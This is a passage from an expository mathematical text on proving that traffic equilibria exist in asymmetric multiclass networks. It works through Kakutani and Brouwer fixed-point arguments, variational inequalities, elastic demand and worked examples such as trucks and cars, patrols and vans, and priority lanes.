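Trucks and cars on the same road have different costs and slow each other down by different amounts. *The Traffic Assignment Problem for Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (Dafermos, 1972) models such traffic by giving each class of users its own cost function and its own effect on the costs of every class. To prove that an equilibrium exists, Dafermos assumed that the classes affect one another symmetrically. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Asymmetrical Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (Braess and Koch, 1979) drops this assumption and shows that convex programming does not work in the general case. Kakutani's theorem does work there, and the proof is short. The proof requires finitely many classes, finitely many routes for each class, and continuous costs.

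### Costs that depend on the whole flow

The notation and the definition of a Wardrop equilibrium stay the same, but the cost cᵣ(h) of a route may now be any continuous function of the whole route flow h. It need not be a sum of road costs. A path still counts as a separate route for each class, so two classes can have different costs on the same path, and one class can delay another without being delayed by it.

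*Nash Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Multiple Populations and Origins–Destinations* (Colombo, Giuzzi and Marcellini, 2024) gives an example with one unit of trucks and one unit of cars on Braess's network. Each of the two routes has a congestible road and a fixed-cost road. For trucks, a congestible road costs 40 times the amount of trucks on it, and a fixed-cost road costs 45. For cars, a congestible road costs 20 times the amount of cars plus 8 times the amount of trucks, and a fixed-cost road costs 30. Both classes divide evenly between the routes, at a cost of 65 for trucks and 44 for cars. When a free link connects the two congestible roads, all the traffic moves onto them, and the cost rises to 80 for trucks and 56 for cars.

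Suppose the link is open only to cars. The trucks return to their even split and their cost of 65. All the cars still use the link, because a congestible road now costs them at most 24 and a fixed road costs 30. Their cost is then 48. Both classes are better off than when trucks can also use the link.

This game has no potential, because trucks delay cars but cars do not delay trucks. One can still find its equilibrium easily by minimising in two stages. The trucks' costs do not depend on the cars, so one can minimise a potential for the trucks alone, then hold the truck flows fixed and minimise a potential for the cars. The same method works for the game with priority for class A at the end of the previous section. But if each class affects the other, neither class's flows can be determined first, and the proof has to treat all the classes at once.

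### The proof

Let Xₖ be the set of all ways to divide class k among its routes, that is, all lists of nonnegative amounts on the routes in Rₖ that add up to dₖ. This set is a simplex scaled by dₖ. A feasible flow for the whole population consists of one point from each of these simplices, so the set of feasible flows is the product

X = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_K,

where K is the number of classes. Every factor is nonempty, compact and convex, and therefore so is X.

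For a flow h, let mₖ(h) be the lowest cost of any route in Rₖ. A best reply of class k is a division g of the class that uses only routes with this cost:

Bₖ(h) = {g in Xₖ : gᵣ > 0 implies cᵣ(h) = mₖ(h)}.

These costs depend on h, not on g. The population's best reply, B(h), is the product of B₁(h), …, B_K(h). If these sets are all nonempty and convex and B has a closed graph, then by Kakutani's theorem some flow h belongs to B(h).

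The best-reply sets are nonempty. Because Rₖ is finite, at least one route attains the minimum mₖ(h), and sending all of class k along that route is a best reply.

Bₖ(h) is convex because any weighted average of two best replies g and g′ is also a best reply. The amounts in the average still add up to dₖ, and any route that carries traffic in the average also carries traffic in g or g′, so it has cost mₖ(h). In the triangle for three routes, Bₖ(h) is a corner if one route is cheapest, an edge if two tie for cheapest, and the whole triangle if all three do. A product of convex sets is convex, so B(h) is convex.

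To show that B has a closed graph, suppose that flows h¹, h², h³, … converge to h and that best replies gⁿ in B(hⁿ) converge to g. We must show that g belongs to B(h). Let r be a route of class k with gᵣ > 0. Since gⁿᵣ converges to gᵣ, it is positive for all large n, and so cᵣ(hⁿ) ≤ cₛ(hⁿ) for every s in Rₖ. The costs are continuous, so letting n go to infinity gives cᵣ(h) ≤ cₛ(h) for every s in Rₖ, which means that r is a least-cost route for class k under h. Routes that carry traffic in every gⁿ but none in g need no check, because the definition of a best reply restricts only the routes in use.

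Kakutani's theorem gives a flow h that belongs to B(h). Under this flow, every route that class k uses has cost mₖ(h), the lowest cost in Rₖ, which is Wardrop's condition. No driver has to randomise, because we can line up the drivers of class k along an interval of length dₖ, cut it into pieces of length hᵣ, one for each route r in Rₖ, and send everyone in a piece along its route.

Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, use a formulation that shortens the checking. In the notation used here, g is a best reply to h exactly when

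Σ gᵣ(cᵣ(h) − mₖ(h)) ≤ 0,

summing over all classes k and all routes r in Rₖ. No term of the sum can be negative, so the inequality forces every term to be zero, and then only cheapest routes carry traffic. The left-hand side is linear in g, which makes B(h) convex, and continuous in g and h together, which makes the graph closed. Lacker and Ramanan apply the same idea to distributions of players over types and actions, so their theorem also covers infinitely many kinds of driver.

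### Restricted routes and falling costs

The proof uses the route sets Rₖ in two places, the definition of Xₖ and the minimum mₖ(h). If a regulation closes a route to class k, Xₖ loses a coordinate and the minimum is taken over one fewer route. Each Rₖ must be finite, and it must be nonempty if class k has any traffic. The sets are otherwise arbitrary. They can be identical, overlapping or disjoint across classes, and they need not be related to the classes' costs. Lacker and Ramanan's model assigns each type of player a closed set of permitted actions, and their general theorem requires this set to vary continuously with the type. They point out that this requirement holds automatically when there are finitely many types and actions.

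The proof from cheapest routes works whether costs rise or fall with traffic. Farokhi and colleagues prove existence for several types of vehicle by a different method, which does depend on how costs change with traffic. They imagine one player for each type, who chooses all the routes of that type to minimise its potential while the traffic of the other types stays fixed. An equilibrium among these players is an equilibrium of the traffic game, and a standard theorem for finitely many players guarantees one if each potential is convex. This requires that a type's cost on a road not fall as more vehicles of that type use it. Trucks that save fuel by driving in convoy can violate this condition, since the fuel that another truck saves the others may outweigh the delay it causes them.

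The existence of an equilibrium does not depend on costs being nondecreasing, but when costs fall as traffic grows, a small group of drivers may gain by switching roads together. Colombo and colleagues give an example with one unit of traffic and two roads, where the first costs 1 + 3x when it carries x and the second costs 3 − y when it carries y. The only Wardrop equilibrium is an even split, with a cost of 2.5 on both roads. No single driver can gain by switching, but if a group of size ε moves from the first road to the second, the cost there falls to 2.5 − ε and everyone in the group gains. They also prove that small groups cannot gain by switching together if the costs are continuous and nondecreasing in each class's traffic, and also either convex or continuously differentiable.

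They also allow a cost to grow to infinity as a road jams, and prove existence using Brouwer's theorem. The Kakutani proof allows this as well, because it only compares costs, and the comparisons still hold in the limit even when a cost becomes infinite. But if the roads cannot carry the demand, the equilibrium may be of little use to a planner, since every route open to a class may have infinite cost.

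### Patrols and vans

In the following example each class affects the other, and in opposite directions. Patrols and vans, each with total mass 1, choose between two roads. Patrols look for vans, so a patrol's cost is 1 minus the mass of vans on its road. Vans avoid patrols, so a van's cost is the mass of patrols on its road. Let p be the mass of patrols on road 1 and v the mass of vans there. The costs are:

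| | Road 1 | Road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 1 − v | v |
| Van | p | 1 − p |

Suppose that p is above 1/2 in equilibrium. Road 2 then costs vans less, so they all take it and v = 0. But with v = 0, road 2 also costs patrols less, so p = 0, a contradiction. If p is below 1/2, all vans take road 1, so v = 1. Road 1 then costs patrols less, so p = 1, again a contradiction. Hence p = 1/2, and patrols use both roads. The two roads must therefore cost patrols the same, so 1 − v = v and v = 1/2. With half of each class on each road, every cost is 1/2 and nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one.

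We can see the same result by drawing the best-reply map on the square of feasible flows (p, v). The lines p = 1/2 and v = 1/2 divide this square into four smaller ones. Inside each small square both classes have a strict preference, so the best reply is a single corner of the large square, and this corner always lies in a neighbouring small square. For instance, if p and v are both above 1/2, the reply is p = 1 and v = 0. On the dividing lines away from the centre, one class is indifferent and the reply is an edge of the large square, but the flow is not on that edge. At the centre both classes are indifferent and the reply is the whole square, so the centre is the only fixed point.

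No potential has these costs as its derivatives, because that would require the two classes to affect each other's costs equally. An additional unit of vans on a road lowers the patrols' cost there by 1, while an additional unit of patrols raises the vans' cost by 1. Measuring the two classes' costs in different units would not make these effects equal, since it only multiplies them by positive numbers and so leaves one negative and the other positive.

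A round trip rules out more general rescalings too. Start with everyone on road 1, and let one class at a time move to the road it prefers:

| Patrols on | Vans on | Patrols' cost (if they switched) | Vans' cost (if they switched) | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road 1 | road 1 | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | vans |
| road 1 | road 2 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | patrols |
| road 2 | road 2 | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | vans |
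| road 2 | road 1 | 1 (0) | 0 (1) | patrols |

After the fourth move, everyone is back on road 1. A class's costs do not depend on its own traffic, so each driver's cost drops from 1 to 0 whether they switch early or late in the move. No function can decrease whenever drivers move to a lower-cost road, because it would have to decrease in all four moves and still return to its starting value. Applying an increasing function to either class's costs does not change which road its drivers prefer, so the same cycle occurs.

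There is still a function that has its minimum at the equilibrium. Add up, over all drivers, the amount by which each one's cost exceeds the cheaper road's. In this example the total is

1 − min(p, 1 − p) − min(v, 1 − v),

which is zero only at p = v = 1/2. One can write down a total of this kind for any game with finitely many classes and finite continuous costs, and it always has a minimum. But the minimiser is an equilibrium only if the minimum is zero, and to know that it is zero one already needs a proof that an equilibrium exists.

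The continuum also matters here. Suppose there were only three patrols and three vans, each with weight 1/3. Three vans cannot divide evenly between the two roads, so every patrol wants the road with more vans. Once all the patrols are there, every van wants the other road, and the patrols then want to follow. No fixed assignment of drivers to roads is therefore an equilibrium, and the six drivers would have to randomise. With a continuum, half of each class can take each road.

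The proof gives no procedure for finding the fixed point, and repeated best replies can cycle forever. In *Computing solutions of the multiclass network equilibrium problem with affine cost functions*, Meunier and Pradeau (2014) described computing a multiclass equilibrium as an open problem for general costs. For affine costs, which are a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, they gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the numbers of junctions and classes are fixed. When a network has very many routes, even a single best reply can be long to write out. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* avoids listing the routes by describing the reply as the solution of a linear program in each class's road flows, which works when a class may use every path from its origin to its destination.

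### Priority lanes

The game of Li and colleagues, in which drivers can pay a fee ω to go first, is a recent application of the finite-class proof. The two options on each road are called the priority lane and the regular lane, although everyone uses the same road. The driver in position z of the queue has a delay of az + b. If v drivers pay and u do not, the first group occupies the positions from 0 to v and the second those from v to v + u. Each driver's delay is the average for the group, so the costs are

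av/2 + b + ω in the priority lane, and av + au/2 + b in the regular lane.

These costs have no potential, because drivers who pay delay those who do not, but not the reverse.

A potential exists for the total traffic on each road, and the running example shows what it leaves out. Suppose the two lanes are on road 1, with a = 2 and b = 0, road 2 still has a constant cost of 1/2, and the fee is 0.4. The threshold 2ω/a, below which nobody pays and above which everybody does, is then also 0.4. Road 1 therefore costs x if its total x is below 0.4, and x + 0.4 if it is above. At exactly 0.4, the cost ranges from 0.4 if nobody pays to 0.8 if everybody does. Integrating these costs gives a convex potential with a kink at 0.4. Its minimum is at the kink, because road 1 costs less than road 2 just below it and more just above.

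The minimiser gives the total traffic on road 1 but not how many of those drivers pay, and most divisions of that total are not equilibria. If none of them pay, road 1 costs 0.4 and drivers on road 2 want to switch to it, while if all of them pay, road 1 costs 0.8 and its drivers want to leave. In equilibrium, 0.1 of the traffic is on road 1 and pays, 0.3 is on road 1 and does not, and every driver's cost is 1/2.

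In this example the cost of road 2 determines the division. In a larger network many routes can pass through the same road, and Li and colleagues object that these routes may require different divisions on it. Convex analysis can remove this difficulty for their linear delays. At a minimum of the potential, one can choose a single slope for each road, between the slopes on the two sides of its kink, so that the optimality conditions hold for all routes at once. That slope is the cost the road must have, which is 1/2 in the example, and it determines how many drivers pay. Minimisation can therefore work, but it needs this additional argument to recover the lanes from the totals.

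Kakutani's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists in the choice of routes and lanes together. Li and colleagues replace each road by two, one for each lane, so a route with three roads becomes eight routes. Each class still has finitely many routes, and the lane costs are continuous, so the best reply satisfies Kakutani's conditions for the reasons given above. They describe the argument as a simplification of one Smith published in 1979. They restrict the model to linear delays, but existence would follow in the same way for any delays that make the lane costs continuous.

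Equilibria can be compared using the total traffic on each road. At an equilibrium, these totals satisfy a variational inequality, meaning that no other feasible flow has a lower total cost when costs are held at their equilibrium values. Adding the inequalities for two equilibria, as in the uniqueness proof for the potential, shows that every road has the same delay in both. The total travel time is also the same, even if different numbers of drivers pay.

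Li and colleagues also show how to choose the fees so that the equilibrium minimises total travel time. If f is the traffic on a road when total travel time is smallest, the fee should be af/2, which is the delay that an additional driver would impose on the others. In the running example f is 1/4 on road 1, so the fee is 1/4. A quarter of the traffic then takes road 1, where the travel time of 1/4 plus the fee of 1/4 equals the cost of 1/2 on road 2. A single fee for all roads cannot always minimise total travel time. Li and colleagues construct networks in which even the best uniform fee leaves total travel time close to 4/3 of the minimum.

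### Choices made in sequence

A driver may also make a series of choices, each depending on where the last one led. *Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026) models this with finitely many stages, states and actions. A state could be the district a taxi is in, and an action could be choosing the district where it looks for passengers next. The reward for an action and the probabilities of the states it leads to may depend on where all the other drivers are and what they do. When many taxis are in a district, each is less likely to find a passenger, and so less likely to make a trip to another district.

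An equilibrium in this model consists of a policy π, which gives the share of drivers in each state who take each action at each stage, and a distribution μ, which gives the share of drivers in each state at each stage. In equilibrium, drivers take only actions with the highest expected total reward from the current stage on, and μ is the distribution that π produces. Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in μ and π.

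The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to pairs (μ, π) of a distribution and a policy. The reply to a pair consists of every policy that uses only the best actions, together with the distribution that the original pair produces one stage later. Backward induction shows that the expected total rewards are continuous in the pair. The best actions therefore have the same two properties as the cheapest routes in the routing game. Mixtures of them are also best, and actions that are best along a convergent sequence of pairs are best at its limit. In the routing game each class has a fixed demand, but here the number of drivers who face a choice at a later stage depends on earlier choices. The fixed point determines this number along with the policy.

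A potential requires much more than continuity. Liu and colleagues give two sufficient conditions: the rewards satisfy a symmetry condition like the one for route costs, and additional traffic has no net effect, averaged over the population, on the transitions between states. Existing models of taxis searching for passengers satisfy only the first condition, and the same may be true of models of drivers searching for parking. When only the first holds, optimising the potential built from the rewards yields only an approximate equilibrium, in which the values of the actions in use may differ by up to some ε. The existence theorem still provides an exact equilibrium if the rewards and transitions are continuous. All drivers in the model have the same rewards and actions, but taking a product over classes, as in the routing proof, would allow each class its own rewards and permitted actions.

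## Existence from Brouwer's theorem when roads interact and demand varies

Drivers on a side road wait for gaps in the traffic on the main road, and on a narrow two-way street each direction slows the other. Travel time on such a road depends on the flow on other roads as well as its own. If demand is fixed, the best-reply proof covers this case, because it allows route travel times to be any continuous function of the whole flow. A second proof uses a map that sends each flow to a single flow, so Brouwer's theorem is enough. A similar map handles demand that depends on travel times, where the set of feasible flows is not fixed in advance.

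### A junction without a potential

Three roads meet at a junction with no signs or lights, and drivers give way to traffic from their right. Stream 1 therefore waits for stream 2, stream 2 for stream 3, and stream 3 for stream 1. Each stream has one unit of traffic, and its drivers can instead take a bypass of their own, which costs 1. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts of traffic that go through the junction, and suppose the costs there are

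x₁ + x₂ for stream 1, x₂ + x₃ for stream 2, and x₃ + x₁ for stream 3.

If half of each stream uses the junction, every driver has a cost of 1 and nobody can gain by switching.

This game has no potential, because extra traffic in stream 2 raises the cost of stream 1, but extra traffic in stream 1 does not affect the cost of stream 2. We also cannot minimise in stages, as we did for trucks and cars, because every stream has to wait for another, so none can come first. Nagurney (2014), in *Traffic Network Equilibrium*, expects most applications to lack the symmetry that a potential requires.

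### The variational inequality

A flow h satisfies the variational inequality if

Σ cᵣ(h)(h′ᵣ − hᵣ) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow h′,

where the sum runs over all routes of all classes. In other words, if we hold the costs at the values that h creates, no other feasible flow has a lower total cost. Wardrop's condition is equivalent to this inequality.

Suppose first that h is a Wardrop equilibrium, and let mₖ(h) be the lowest cost of any route in Rₖ. Then every route r in Rₖ satisfies

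(cᵣ(h) − mₖ(h))(h′ᵣ − hᵣ) ≥ 0.

If r carries traffic under h, the first factor is zero. If r is empty under h, the first factor is nonnegative and the second is h′ᵣ, which is also nonnegative. When we sum over the routes in Rₖ, the terms with mₖ(h) cancel because h and h′ both send dₖ units of class k. Summing over the classes then gives the variational inequality.

For the converse, suppose h satisfies the inequality but class k has traffic on route r although route s in Rₖ costs less. Moving an amount ε of this traffic from r to s gives a flow h′ for which the sum is ε(cₛ(h) − cᵣ(h)). This is negative, which contradicts the inequality. The proof with the potential used the same transfer, but the expression gave the change in Φ only approximately. Here it is exact because the costs are fixed at their values under h.

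If route costs are sums of road costs, we can regroup the sum by roads and get

Σ tₐ(f)(f′ₐ − fₐ) ≥ 0,

where tₐ may now depend on the whole vector f of road flows. Nagurney credits Smith with stating the equilibrium condition in this form in 1979, and Dafermos with recognising it a year later as a variational inequality, a type of problem for which mathematicians already had a theory.

Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, explain the inequality with a physical analogy. An object in a frictionless container is pushed by a force that varies from place to place. The object stays at rest if the force makes a right or obtuse angle with every direction in which the object could move. For traffic, the container is the set of feasible flows and the force is the negative of the cost vector. In the junction example, the flow can be described by (x₁, x₂, x₃),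 so the container is a cube. The force along each axis is proportional to the cost of the bypass minus the cost of the junction, and it is zero at the centre.

### The projection map

To turn the inequality into a fixed-point problem, let P(z) be the feasible flow nearest to a point z. Such a flow exists because the set X of feasible flows is nonempty and closed. It is unique because X is convex: if two feasible flows were equally near to z, their midpoint would be nearer. Choose any number θ > 0 and define

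g(h) = P(h − θc(h)),

where c(h) is the list of all route costs. Subtracting θc(h) takes most from the most expensive routes. The result usually no longer meets the demands, and the projection P restores them. For a class with two routes, the map moves θ/2 times the cost difference from the dearer route to the cheaper one, or all the traffic on the dearer route if there is less than that. With θ = 1, this is the map that halved the distance to the equilibrium in the running example.

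The fixed points of g are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality. To see this, we need one fact about projections. A feasible flow p is the nearest one to z exactly when

(z − p)·(h′ − p) ≤ 0 for every feasible h′,

where the dot stands for the sum of the products over all routes. If the left-hand side were positive for some h′, a short step from p towards h′ would bring us closer to z. If it is never positive, every h′ is at least as far from z as p is. Now put z = h − θc(h) and p = h. The condition becomes −θc(h)·(h′ − h) ≤ 0, and dividing by −θ gives the variational inequality. The fixed points therefore do not depend on θ.

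Brouwer's theorem also requires g to be continuous. Let p and q be the projections of z and w. Apply the condition above to p with h′ = q, and to q with h′ = p, and add the two inequalities. This gives

|p − q|² ≤ (z − w)·(p − q) ≤ |z − w| |p − q|,

so p and q are no farther apart than z and w. The projection is therefore continuous, and so is g if the costs are continuous. Since g maps the nonempty, compact and convex set X into itself, it has a fixed point, and this fixed point is a Wardrop equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues prove the existence of solutions in this way with θ = 1.

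At the junction, the map replaces x₁ by x₁ − (θ/2)(x₁ + x₂ − 1), cut off at 0 and 1, and treats the other two streams likewise. With θ = 1, each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least 13%. With θ = 2, the map sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (1 − x₂, 1 − x₃, 1 − x₁). If we start with all of stream 1 in the junction and the other two streams on their bypasses, the flow cycles through six corners of the cube and never reaches the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is a fixed point for both values of θ.

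### What the early proofs assumed

Three works from 1979 and 1980 proved existence for interacting roads. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, was concerned with towns, where the delay at a junction depends on the traffic on the intersecting roads. Braess and Koch treated several classes of users in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Asymmetrical Multiclass-User Transportation Networks*. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, proved existence, designed an algorithm and estimated how fast it converges. Aashtiani and Magnanti, whose own theorem followed in December 1980, compare the assumptions:

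| Work | Demand | Route costs | Monotone costs assumed for existence | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | fixed | sums of road costs | no | Brouwer's theorem |
| Braess and Koch | fixed | sums of road costs | yes | Brouwer's theorem |
| Dafermos | fixed | sums of road costs | yes, strongly | theory of variational inequalities |
| Aashtiani and Magnanti | depends on travel times | any continuous positive functions of the flow | no | Brouwer's theorem |

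Road costs are monotone if Σ (tₐ(f) − tₐ(f′))(fₐ − f′ₐ) is never negative, and strongly monotone if this sum is at least α|f − f′|² for some fixed α > 0. When each road's cost depends only on its own traffic, monotone means nondecreasing. When roads interact, monotonicity also requires, roughly, that a road's own traffic affect its cost more than traffic elsewhere does.

Strong monotonicity is a lot to assume, but it gives more than existence. If the costs also do not change too abruptly, the projection map with a small θ shrinks the distance between any two flows by at least a fixed factor. Repeating the map from any starting point then converges to the unique equilibrium at a known rate. The junction example with θ = 1 is a case of this. Strong monotonicity has to be assumed for road flows, not route flows, because, as Aashtiani and Magnanti point out, different route flows can produce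 the same road flows and hence the same costs. Nagurney notes that continuity is enough for existence when demand is fixed.

Ordinary monotonicity is an intermediate case. Smith (1982), in *Junction interactions and monotonicity in traffic assignment*, proved that if costs satisfy monotonicity and continuity conditions at each junction, the equilibria form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. The set may not be convex if costs are continuous but not monotone. In the example of the road that gets quicker with use, the three equilibria were isolated points.

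### Demand that responds to travel times

So far every class has sent a fixed amount of traffic. But people may stay at home or take the train when the roads are slow, and the number of trips from a suburb to one shopping centre depends on the travel time to another. The traffic then determines the travel times, the travel times determine the demand, and the demand determines which flows are feasible.

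Boyles and colleagues illustrate this circular dependence with a bus system. With x thousand passengers, the average delay is 10 + x minutes, and if the delay is t minutes, 20 − t thousand people take the bus (none if t is above 20). So x thousand passengers create a delay that attracts 10 − x thousand passengers. This continuous function maps the interval from 0 to 10 into itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies. The fixed point is 5,000 passengers with a delay of 15 minutes.

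With one route, a single function describes the whole circle. Aashtiani and Magnanti treat a network in which each class k has an arbitrary nonempty list Rₖ of routes, the cost cᵣ(h) of a route may depend on the whole flow, and the demand Dₖ(u) may depend on the travel times u of all classes. A class here can also stand for a mode of transport, with its own copy of the network. Their equilibrium is a pair (h, u) of nonnegative vectors with

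cᵣ(h) ≥ uₖ and hᵣ(cᵣ(h) − uₖ) = 0 for every route r in Rₖ,

Σ hᵣ = Dₖ(u) for every class k, summing over the routes r in Rₖ.

The first line is Wardrop's condition. The product is zero only if route r is empty or has travel time uₖ, so class k's traffic uses only routes with travel time uₖ, and no route in Rₖ has a shorter one. The second line requires the traffic to match the demand at these travel times.

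To obtain a form that suits a fixed-point theorem, Aashtiani and Magnanti replace the second line by

Σ hᵣ ≥ Dₖ(u) and uₖ(Σ hᵣ − Dₖ(u)) = 0.

Each condition now requires a variable and a function to be nonnegative and their product to be zero, which makes this a complementarity problem. The new version allows a class's traffic to exceed its demand only if uₖ = 0.

Some cases of variable demand reduce to fixed demand. If the total number of travellers is fixed but they choose their destinations freely, Nagurney joins all the destinations to one artificial end point with zero-cost links. Choosing a destination is then part of choosing a route, so the proof for fixed demand applies.

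### A map on a cube

Write [y]⁺ for y if y is positive and for 0 otherwise. A number z satisfies z = [z − F]⁺ exactly when z ≥ 0, F ≥ 0 and zF = 0: if z is positive, F must be zero, and if z is zero, F must not be negative. The complementarity problem is therefore the fixed-point problem for the map that replaces

hᵣ by [hᵣ + uₖ − cᵣ(h)]⁺ and uₖ by [uₖ + Dₖ(u) − Σ hᵣ]⁺.

Traffic on a route rises if the route costs less than uₖ, and uₖ rises if the demand exceeds the traffic.

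Brouwer's theorem does not yet apply, because h and u can be arbitrarily large and the map need not keep them within any bounded set. Aashtiani and Magnanti therefore cut it off. They choose a number K₁ larger than any demand Dₖ(u) can ever be. They then choose K₂ larger than K₁ and larger than any route cost that can arise while every hᵣ lies between 0 and K₁. Such a K₂ exists because continuous costs are bounded on a bounded closed set. The truncated map replaces

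hᵣ by min{K₁, [hᵣ + uₖ − cᵣ(h)]⁺} and uₖ by min{K₂, [uₖ + Dₖ(u) − Σ hᵣ]⁺}.

This is a continuous map from a box (Aashtiani and Magnanti call it a cube) to itself, so it has a fixed point. It is the projection map again, with θ = 1 and the box in place of X.

Truncation can create false fixed points, which are fixed only because the map's values are cut off at the edge of the box. In the bus system, the cost is 10 + h and the demand is 20 − u, so the true solution is h = 5 and u = 15. With K₁ = 3 and K₂ = 20, the point h = 3 and u = 17 would be a false fixed point. The demand at 17 minutes is 3, and the map would raise h to 7 without the limit K₁. But the delay with 3,000 passengers is 13 minutes, not 17. With K₁ = 21 and K₂ = 12, the point h = 2 and u = 12 would be a false fixed point, with 2,000 passengers and a demand for 8,000.

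The choice of K₁ and K₂ rules out both errors. Let (h, u) be a fixed point of the truncated map.

*No uₖ equals K₂.* Suppose some uₖ does. By the choice of K₂, uₖ is larger than the cost of every route r in Rₖ, so the map raises hᵣ unless hᵣ is already at its upper bound K₁. Since the map leaves hᵣ unchanged, hᵣ equals K₁. The traffic of class k is then at least K₁, which exceeds its demand. But the map lowers any positive uₖ when traffic exceeds demand, so uₖ could not have stayed at K₂.

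*If some hᵣ equals K₁, the limit has no effect on it.* The traffic of class k again exceeds its demand, so uₖ must be zero, because the map would lower any positive value. The map then replaces hᵣ by K₁ − cᵣ(h), or by zero if this is negative. Since hᵣ stays at K₁, the cost cᵣ(h) must be zero, so hᵣ would stay at K₁ even without the limit.

Every fixed point of the truncated map is therefore a fixed point of the original map, so it solves the complementarity problem. For the bus system, K₁ = 21 and K₂ = 32 are large enough, and the only fixed point is the true solution.

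### Why costs are positive and demand is bounded

The argument so far has needed only nonnegative costs. Positive costs ensure that a solution of the complementarity problem is an equilibrium, where traffic must equal demand. If class k had more traffic than its demand, uₖ would be zero. Since demand is nonnegative, some route would carry traffic, and its cost would equal uₖ, which is impossible when costs are positive. This can fail when costs are zero. For example, if a single road costs nothing and demand is 1, five units of traffic and u = 0 solve the complementarity problem, although traffic exceeds demand.

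If the other assumptions hold, an equilibrium exists even when a road is free. We can add a small ε > 0 to every route cost and take an equilibrium of the new game. Because demand is bounded, these equilibria stay within a bounded set, so some sequence of them converges as ε shrinks to zero. By continuity, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

Bounded demand makes K₁ possible. Nagurney, who presents a similar truncation, explains that it should lose nothing because bounded demand keeps the flows bounded, bounded flows keep the costs bounded, and the costs limit u. Demand is automatically bounded in many models. In the logit model, for example, a fixed number of travellers divide between car and bus in proportions that depend on the two travel times, so neither demand can exceed the number of travellers.

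Demand may also grow without limit as travel time approaches zero. Suppose a road with flow h has travel time 1 + h, and demand at travel time u is 6/u. The equilibrium is h = 2 and u = 3, although the demand function is unbounded. Aashtiani and Magnanti handle such cases by assuming that every route's travel time stays above some ε > 0 and that demand is bounded whenever all travel times are at least ε. They subtract ε from the travel time function of every route, shift the demand functions to match, apply their theorem, and add ε back to the resulting travel times.

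Without a bound on demand, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose car and bus have separate routes with costs 1 + h₁ and 1 + h₂, and the demand for each mode is 1 plus the travel time of the other. Demand is then at least 1 for both modes, so in equilibrium both would carry traffic and their travel times would equal their route costs. This would require h₁ = 2 + h₂ and h₂ = 2 + h₁, which is impossible. All the functions are continuous and the costs are positive, but both demands are unbounded.

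### Comparing projection with the best reply

For fixed demand, h satisfies the variational inequality exactly when it has the lowest total cost of all feasible flows, with costs held at c(h). This means h is a best reply to itself, so the projection map and the best-reply map have the same fixed points. Away from equilibrium, the best reply moves a whole class however small the difference in cost, while the projection moves flow by an amount that depends on the size of the difference. This is why the projection is continuous and single-valued.

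Neither proof assumes that costs rise with traffic. In the earlier example, a road with cost 1 − x runs beside a road with cost 1/2. The projection map sends x to x + (θ/2)(x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, the same three equilibria found earlier. Aashtiani and Magnanti likewise use monotonicity only for uniqueness.

The best reply has the advantage of allowing infinite costs. The projection requires finite costs, because h − θc(h) is undefined if a cost is infinite.

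### Several populations and jammed roads

Colombo and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their 2024 theorem. They consider several populations, each of total size 1 and with its own origin, destination and costs. A population's cost on a road is a continuous function of how much of each population uses that road, and it may become infinite. From these assumptions alone, they prove that a Nash equilibrium exists, meaning that each population satisfies Wardrop's condition.

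Their proof first compresses the route costs to the range from 0 to 1, replacing c by c/(1 + c) and an infinite cost by 1. This keeps the routes in the same order. Let bᵣ be the compressed cost of route r, and let b be the average over the population's drivers. The map changes hᵣ to

hᵣ − λ(bᵣ − b),

sets negative amounts to zero, and divides the results by their sum S so that the population again has size 1. The constant λ is 1/(2n), where n is the largest number of routes of any population. With this choice S is at least 1/2, so the division is always possible and the map is continuous. By Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point.

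At a fixed point, every route in use satisfies λ(bᵣ − b) = (1 − S)hᵣ, so the differences bᵣ − b on these routes are all positive, all negative or all zero. Since b is the average of the bᵣ, they must all be zero, and all routes in use have the same cost. An unused route must have bᵣ ≥ b, since otherwise the map would send traffic to it, so Wardrop's condition holds.

In one of their examples, two populations share a central road whose cost becomes infinite when it carries one unit of traffic. Each population also has its own highway. A journey on the central road costs 2 + s/(1 − s), where s is the total traffic there, and a journey on a highway costs 2 plus the traffic on that highway. In equilibrium, about 22% of each population takes the central road, and every journey costs about 2.78. If roadworks add a delay of 1/2 to the first population's highway, half of that population takes the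 central road, the second population leaves it altogether, and every journey costs 3. The central road never jams because drivers switch to the highways long before its cost becomes infinite.

Aashtiani and Magnanti's theorem already covers this model when costs are finite. Fixed demand is a special case of bounded demand, and we can make all costs positive by adding 1 to the cost of every route, which changes no driver's preferences. Colombo and colleagues add the case of infinite costs. They mention roads that affect one another as a possible extension. Their existence proof works unchanged for such roads because it uses only the continuity of the route costs.

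## A population in which every driver may differ

The proofs so far assume finitely many classes of drivers, with the same costs and routes for everyone in a class. Real drivers differ in how they value time, which roads they dislike and where they are going, so a model may need separate cost functions for each of them. If each driver forms a separate class, every class has weight zero and sends zero flow along every route, whichever route the driver chooses. The set of feasible flows also becomes a product of infinitely many factors, but Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems apply only in finitely many dimensions.

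Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's theorem to a continuum of players who may all have different payoffs. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2019), in *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, recall that economists already had models of markets and cooperative games with infinitely many players, but had not yet modeled noncooperative games this way. Their typical example is commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into the city every morning.

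### Drivers as points of a measure space

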